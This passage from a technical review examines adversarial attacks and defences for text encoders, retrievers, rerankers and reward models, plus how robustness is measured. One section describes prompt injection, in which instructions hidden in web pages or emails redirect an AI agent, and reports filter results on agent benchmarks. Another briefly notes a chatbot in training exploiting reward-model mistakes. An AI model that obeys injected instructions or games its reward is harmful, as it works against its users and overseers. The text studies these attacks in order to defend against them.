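Robustness and clean performance often rose together. The combination made all three models much harder to attack and improved ranking quality by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker. The reward model lost 0.4 points. Because Tamber and colleagues chose training strengths that caused little loss of clean performance, the table doesn't show how much robustness is possible at that level of loss.

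The poor transfer between word edits and inserted text varied between models. Training the reranker against either attack made it slightly more vulnerable to the other, but training the reward model on inserted text helped more against edits than PGD did. Combining the training attacks avoided most of these gaps, although the retriever still gave a higher score to about one in ten texts with an inserted sentence.

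The encoder, used as a retriever, was the easiest of the three to manipulate. With guided token swaps, an attacker needed an average of 16 edits to push an irrelevant passage to the top of its results, and 24 after combined training. Against the reranker, the attacker needed 62 edits, and 151 after combined training. The retriever was easier to manipulate even though the passage had to outrank 8.8 million others, compared with about 100 for the reranker. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, so size may not explain the difference.

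Tamber and colleagues compared sizes more directly by testing three versions of another reward model, based on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as they know, none had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often on larger models. These results are mixed, like those for GREATER's backbones, and neither test measures how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy at each size.

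### Adversarial training with a frozen encoder

An AI agent that reads web pages and emails may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, remove suspicious sentences before the agent reads the text. They represent sentence $s_j$ in a text $s$, retrieved for a user's request $q$, as

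$$x_j=\big[\,\phi(s_j),\ \ \phi(q,s)-\phi(q,s_{-j})\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder's output and $s_{-j}$ is the text without the sentence. The first half describes the sentence alone, and the second describes how much it changes the representation of the request and text together. A sentence about sending money might be normal after a request to pay a bill but suspicious after a request for the weather.

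The encoder stays frozen, and only a small network that classifies $x_j$ learns from the attacks. Its loss is

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{orig}},$$

so $\alpha$ sets the share of the adversarial loss. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of adversarial example. One perturbs the vector $x_j$ of a malicious sentence with a single gradient step, and the other uses paraphrases of malicious sentences that a language model wrote in advance. In the tests, an attacker repeatedly reworded its instructions in response to earlier failures.

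The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are collections of agent tasks, and AgentDyn's are longer and more complex. Without a filter, the agent completed 65.8% of the ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, and 52.5% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, the figures were 46.7% and 35.1%.

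| Adversarial weight $\alpha$ | AgentDojo, perturbed vectors | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDyn, perturbed vectors | AgentDyn, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 / 7.6 | 58.8 / 8.1 | 27.3 / 10.7 | 27.8 / 10.4 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 26.3 / 8.1 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 24.7 / 6.9 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
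| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 1.9 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 41.5 / 2.1 | 20.5 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

The attacks probably did not cause the drop of about 9 points on AgentDyn between weights of 0 and 0.001, because at 0.001 they contribute almost nothing to the loss. The model with a weight of 0 had no extra fine-tuning, while the others trained for three more epochs. The AgentDyn results also vary a lot. Raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, which should remove fewer sentences, lowered the share of completed tasks from 36.7% to 23.3%.

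The rows from 0.001 down are a fairer comparison. Raising the weight to 0.01 with perturbed vectors cut attack success on AgentDojo from 7.6% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 9 percentage points. At 0.05, the agent completed very few tasks on AgentDyn, probably because the filter removed too many ordinary sentences.

Because the encoder was frozen, this trade-off can't come from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Moving the boundary between "malicious" and "ordinary" was enough to cause it. Dong and colleagues' explanation may still account for part of the trade-off when the encoder is trained, but freezing the encoder doesn't fully prevent it.

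Training on perturbed vectors and training on paraphrases gave similar results at low weights, although embedding-space training has often done little against word substitutions. It may work better here because it perturbs the encoder's output, as SMAAT does. Perturbing vectors also does not require a language model to write examples.

The best weight depends on the application, and an average over applications hides this. With paraphrases and a weight of 0.05, no attacks succeeded in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and the agent completed 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 50.0% at a weight of 0.001. In the travel tasks, attacks also stopped succeeding, but the share of completed tasks fell from 55.0% to 11.7%.

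### What a lost point of accuracy costs

When a comment filter becomes less accurate, the harm depends on which kind of error increases. Suppose a website receives a million comments a day, 1% of them abusive. A one-point drop in accuracy means 10,000 more mistakes a day. Those could all be ordinary comments wrongly blocked, or they could all be abusive comments missed, in which case a filter that used to catch all the abuse would now catch none. Clean accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer needs to know the two error rates separately.

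False alarms are especially serious for detectors of machine-written text because they can lead to false accusations against writers. GREATER's error rate on human writing is missing, and this omission matters more than a small difference in attack success.

A filter for agents makes a decision about every sentence, so small error rates add up. If it wrongly removes 1% of ordinary sentences and its errors are independent, a text of 50 sentences has a 39% chance of losing at least one. A removed sentence may contain a price or address the agent needs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent protected by another filter, built on DeBERTaV3-base, completed none of the ordinary AgentDyn tasks.

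In search, a lost point usually means that good results appear lower on the page. The ranking measure used by Tamber and colleagues, NDCG@10, gives less credit to relevant passages further down the top ten. If a query has only one relevant passage, moving it from first to second place lowers that query's score from 100 to 63. A one-point drop in the average could therefore come from this change in about 3 queries in 100. If a reranker follows the retriever, such a change may do no harm because the reranker reorders the results, but it can't recover a passage that falls out of the retriever's top 100.

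For a reward model, losing some accuracy on clean data in exchange for robustness can be worthwhile, because the chatbot in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a strongly adversarially trained one, which did worse on clean data. A third language model compared the chatbots' answers and judged the second chatbot's better in 45.8% of cases and the first's better in 38.9%.

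## Checks on how robustness is measured

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far come from programs that swap words until a classifier changes its answer. A low figure may mean that the swaps changed which label is correct, while a high one may mean only that the program searched poorly or that the model had already trained on the same kind of swap.

### Whether word swaps preserve meaning

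Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran each attack on 1,000 AG News items and 1,000 Yelp reviews, then took 100 word swaps per attack and showed each swap to five crowd workers. The workers saw the changed word highlighted among its neighbours and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

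| Attack | Average rating | Valid swaps | Valid attacks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning. It is an estimate, because the workers never judged a whole altered text. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if all its swaps are, and they calculate

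$$P(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,v^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $v$ is the share of valid swaps. With TextFooler's $v=0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three.

This estimate assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, the true share of valid attacks is higher, perhaps approaching 24% for TextFooler, which would still leave about three quarters of the attacks invalid. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high, because readers should be less willing to accept several changes together than any one of them alone.

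A more serious limitation is that a change of meaning doesn't always change the correct label. Replacing one football club with another changes what a news item means, but the item still belongs under sports. The figure of 96% to 99% therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks that make the old label wrong. In sentiment classification, a change of meaning changes the label more often, because the words an attack changes are often the ones that express the opinion.

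### Stricter limits on the attack

TextFooler is supposed to reject altered texts that differ too much from the original. But the published program compares each new version with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large one. Hauser and colleagues corrected this and then raised the required similarity. Both similarity scores in the table have a maximum of 1, and the other columns give attack success rates in per cent.

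| Version of TextFooler | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence check | 88.79 | 91.40 |
| As published (word similarity 0.50, sentence similarity 0.88) | 84.99 | 90.47 |
| Same limits, compared with the original text | 24.95 | 49.22 |
| Word similarity 0.70, sentence similarity 0.90 | 11.63 | 25.18 |
| Word similarity 0.80, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.51 | 11.09 |

The published sentence check made almost no difference. Changing it to compare with the original text cut the attack's success rate on AG News by 60 points, with the same limits. BERT's robust accuracy is about 14% under the published attack, 71% under the corrected one and 87% under the strictest, compared with a clean accuracy of 94.6%. A defence that lowers clean accuracy by 3 points looks worthwhile if it can recover some of an 80-point loss, but much less so if the loss is only 7 points.

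*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found a similar drop, from over 80% to under 20%, when it aligned the limits with human judgement. It also traced TextFooler's apparent advantage over an earlier genetic attack to looser limits. Robust accuracies from different papers can therefore be compared only if the limits match.

The strictest row does not show the true vulnerability either, because automatic similarity scores reject some good swaps along with the bad ones. Crowd workers accepted several swaps that strict limits would exclude. The scores can also let bad swaps through. BAE already required a sentence similarity of 0.94, yet its swaps got the worst ratings.

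### When keeping the old answer is a mistake

If an edit changes a review's true label, a model that keeps its original prediction is wrong, but the usual test counts it as robust. A model whose predictions never change can therefore score higher than one that classifies every edited review correctly.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* measured this mistake directly with an antonym attack, which replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. In one example from MNLI, the first sentence implies the claim that "employers" have continued to drive. After the attack changes "employers" to "employee", the claim no longer follows, but BERT is still 99.5% confident that it does.

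In the paper's next test, training BERT with SAFER, which randomly swaps synonyms in the training texts, cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 10.6% over three runs but raised that of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's clean accuracy hardly changed (84.0% to 83.8%), so the two usual measures, clean accuracy and the success rate of synonym attacks, would not have revealed its greater vulnerability to antonym attacks.

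The effect depends on the training method. A2T, which changes fewer words, left the antonym figure almost unchanged for both models (56.5% and 56.8%) while lowering BERT's synonym figure to 21.7%. The antonym test has some label errors, since an opposite word doesn't always change the answer. For example, changing the weather from "great" to "bad" in a clause unrelated to the question leaves the answer the same. These errors affect the models before and after training alike, so they don't explain the increase. FreeLB's lower accuracy on CLINE's hand-edited contrast sets supports the same conclusion.

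### What human-checked examples add

One reply to Hauser and colleagues is that models also fail on examples that people have checked. On AdvGLUE, where workers confirmed the labels of the automatically altered texts, ELECTRA-large's average score still falls from 93.16 to 41.69.

Wang and colleagues write that around 90% of the automatic examples change the meaning or mislead people, but their breakdown of the filtering supports a lower figure. The filters for poor transfer between models and for too many changed words removed 60% to 80% of all the examples, and neither problem makes a label wrong. Of the examples that reached the workers, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20% to 30% because they chose a different label. That leaves roughly a third to a half with a clear, unchanged label, far more than Hauser and colleagues' 1% to 4%. The difference is plausible because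 Wang and colleagues' workers judged the label of a whole text that had already passed a limit on changed words, not whether each swap preserved the meaning.

A different weakness of AdvGLUE scores is that they come from examples selected for difficulty. TextFooler fooled the attacked models on 95.4% of the SST-2 sentences they had classified correctly, but only 9.0% of the sentences yielded an altered version that passed all the filters. ELECTRA's accuracy of 41.69 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could fool it on more than half of ordinary texts. The 9.0% is closer to a lower bound on how often a valid attack exists, since the filters also removed valid examples that fooled only one model.

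The selection also lowers the scores of the models that Wang and colleagues used to make the examples. BERT-large gets 33.0% on the sentiment task, which is below chance, as expected for sentences chosen because they fool a BERT. ELECTRA's drop is better evidence of a weakness, because no attack targeted it. People do much better than any of the models. A randomly chosen worker matched the majority label 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, though this slightly overstates human accuracy because the worker's own vote counts towards the majority. So BERT-like encoders have a real weakness, but attacks with loose limits exaggerate its size.

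### How extreme confidence hides a weakness

Measurement errors can also overstate robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can appear up to three times as robust as it is simply because it is too confident.

TextFooler finds the important words by deleting each in turn and watching the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a model's score for "negative" exceeds its score for "positive" by 4. Without the word "dull" the gap is 3, and without "film" it is 3.9. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax gives these probabilities of "negative":

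| Temperature | Full review | Without "dull" | Without "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.20% | 95.26% | 98.02% |
| 0.1 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 1,000 | 50.10% | 50.08% | 50.10% |

At a temperature of 1, the drop is 2.9 points for "dull" and 0.2 for "film", so the attack starts with "dull". At 0.1, the drop for "dull" is about one part in ten trillion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds all three probabilities to exactly 1, so the attack can no longer rank the words. At 1,000, the drops are tiny but are not rounded away. The model answers "negative" throughout the table, so its real vulnerability is the same at every temperature.

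Raina and colleagues confirmed this with a DeBERTa model trained on MR. Lowering the temperature after training raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, although its prediction for any given text stayed the same. TextFooler's word rankings at the lowered and normal temperatures had a correlation of only 0.29.

Training can produce the same effect by accident. When Raina and colleagues scaled every update of the model's weights to the same length, average confidence on clean reviews rose from about 97% to nearly 100%. This scaling is separate from PGD's normalised steps in the embeddings. PGD with the scaling appeared to reach 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 19.9% without it.

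### The test that exposes it

The remedy is to rescale the model's scores so that the attack can use them. The tester fits a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on held-out clean texts, divides the scores by it, and runs the attack on the rescaled model. The tester then feeds the altered texts to the original model. Dividing all scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

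After this recalibration, the overconfident DeBERTa's robustness fell from 54.4% to its original 17.8%, and that of PGD with scaled updates fell from 58.0% to 17.7%. Recalibration didn't work on a model with extremely low confidence, so Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage.

Recalibration barely changed the scores for ordinary adversarial training. Without scaled updates, PGD scored 19.92% before recalibration and 19.90% after, and FreeLB scored 19.51% before and 19.50% after. The small gains from embedding-space training in this experiment are therefore not an artifact of miscalibration.

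The test requires access to the model's scores. An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities can't rescale them and may have to reuse texts that fooled another model. Raina and colleagues tried this on another overconfident DeBERTa, using texts that had fooled the plain one. Its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 18.4% after recalibration. Hiding the signal thus gives some protection against an attacker with limited access, without improving the classifier.

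### Whether temperature-based training passes

Training at a high temperature tends to produce an overconfident model. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 4 between the model's scores gives 98% confidence, but at a temperature of 10 it takes a gap of 40 to reach the same confidence. If the model is trained at 10 and run at the ordinary temperature of 1, a gap of 40 gives a probability indistinguishable from 100%. Raina and colleagues found that training at a high temperature does widen the gaps in this way.

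They still recommend training at a high temperature because part of the gain survives recalibration. A DeBERTa trained on MR at a temperature of 200 scored 56.6% under TextFooler before recalibration and 26.8% after it, compared with 18.8% for a recalibrated model trained at a temperature of 1. Recalibration therefore removed about four fifths of the apparent gain and left 8 points. The high-temperature model also scored 3 to 14 points higher under the other three attacks and lost 1 point of clean accuracy.

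At a temperature of 10, Raina and colleagues found gains on MR of 4 to 5 points for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa after recalibration. Wang and Lin's benchmark used the same temperature and found gains of 31 to 38 points on the same reviews, but reported no recalibration. The two experiments also differ in other ways, since Wang and Lin's plain models were much easier to attack. Still, most of the advantage of temperature-based training in that benchmark is probably an illusion, and its top ranking is uncertain until someone repeats the attacks on recalibrated models.

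The real part of the gain doesn't appear in every setting either. On the full AG News training set, a temperature of 20 lowered robust accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training items, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues don't know why the full dataset gives the opposite result.

### Training on the attack used in the test

Zhu, Liu and colleagues left methods that train on real attacks out of their main comparison, arguing that such training leaks information about the test. A separate experiment shows how much this can affect the results. They ran TextFooler on the SST-2 training set, added the altered sentences to the training data and used PGD with learned step weights as before. BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.06% to 52.5% on SST-2, and from 16.8% to 45.3% on QNLI. Clean accuracy on SST-2 also rose, from 88.99% to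 92.7%, slightly above plain fine-tuning, so these figures alone would suggest that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness had disappeared.

They suggest that attack programs share lists of replacement words, so training on one attack would help even against a different one. Their own experiment can't test this, because TextFooler supplied both the training examples and the test. Better evidence comes from Hauser and colleagues, who ran no attacks during training and only replaced important words with random choices from the word vectors that TextFooler uses. On Yelp, this cut TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 29.8%. It also cut the success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack by about two thirds when those attacks were restricted to words from the same vectors. On AG News, though, BERT-Attack's rate fell only from 20.7% to 18.6%, so sharing a word list doesn't guarantee protection.

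Training on misspellings, which don't rely on a list of synonyms, transfers less well. Raina and colleagues added texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, to the training data for MR. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, accuracy rose by 21 points under DeepWordBug and fell by 1 point under TextFooler.

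A gain of 36 points is unusually large, even for a model trained on the attack used to test it. Jin and colleagues gained 7 points this way, and Bao and colleagues gained 9 on SST-2. When Hauser and colleagues tried it on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded more often. Zhu, Liu and colleagues don't report results for plain fine-tuning on the enlarged training set, so it's unclear how much of their gain came from PGD.

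Training on a known attack is a sensible defence for a developer who expects that attack, but robust accuracy measured against it can't be used to predict how the model will do against an attacker with a different word list.

### What a fair test needs

A comparison of training methods should meet at least these conditions:

- Every method uses the same backbone, since a newer encoder can add more robustness than any of the methods.
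- The results include plain fine-tuning, on both clean and attacked texts.
- The attack runs afresh on each trained model. The overconfident DeBERTa's 52.5% on borrowed texts shows how much a fixed set can miss.
- Each figure averages several training runs with different random seeds.
- Clean and robust accuracy come from the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved copy of the model. Robust accuracy can fall by 30 points in one epoch, so picking the best epoch for each measure separately could describe a model that never existed.

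The table shows how five of the studies do on these checks. The last column records whether the results list clean and adversarial accuracy for the same trained model, as far as this is clear from the papers.

| Study | Same backbone | Plain fine-tuning | Fresh attacks | Several runs | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | three | yes |
| *Balanced Adversarial Training* | yes | yes | yes | three, except A2T | yes |
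| Wang and Lin | yes | yes | yes | not reported | yes |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, main results | yes | yes | yes | not reported | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | not reported | not for InfoBERT |

Wang and colleagues tried several settings for InfoBERT and reported the best clean accuracy and the best AdvGLUE accuracy. These two scores may come from different models.

The lack of repeated runs matters most for small differences. In Raina and colleagues' experiments on MR, the standard deviation between runs under TextFooler was about 0.5 points for plain fine-tuning and PGD, 1.7 for FreeLB and 4.6 for training at a temperature of 200. The 0.35-point gain from adding learned step weights to PGD on RoBERTa could easily be chance. On Wang and Lin's SST-2 test set, PGD beats FreeLB on BERT by 0.16 points under TextFooler, a difference of three sentences out of 1,821.

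Among the studies of added objectives, Bao and colleagues come closest to meeting the conditions. They average five runs and report plain fine-tuning, but they train ADFAR on TextFooler and test it only against attacks that swap synonyms. Wu and colleagues average five runs for CreAT's clean accuracy but measure its robustness on AdvGLUE's fixed examples. Most of GenerAT's robustness figures come from AdvGLUE's small development sets, and its clean results lack a plain baseline. The evidence that detection and consistency losses improve robustness therefore rests largely on fixed examples. Measuring how much these losses reduce clean accuracy requires no attack, so the evidence on clean accuracy avoids most of these problems.
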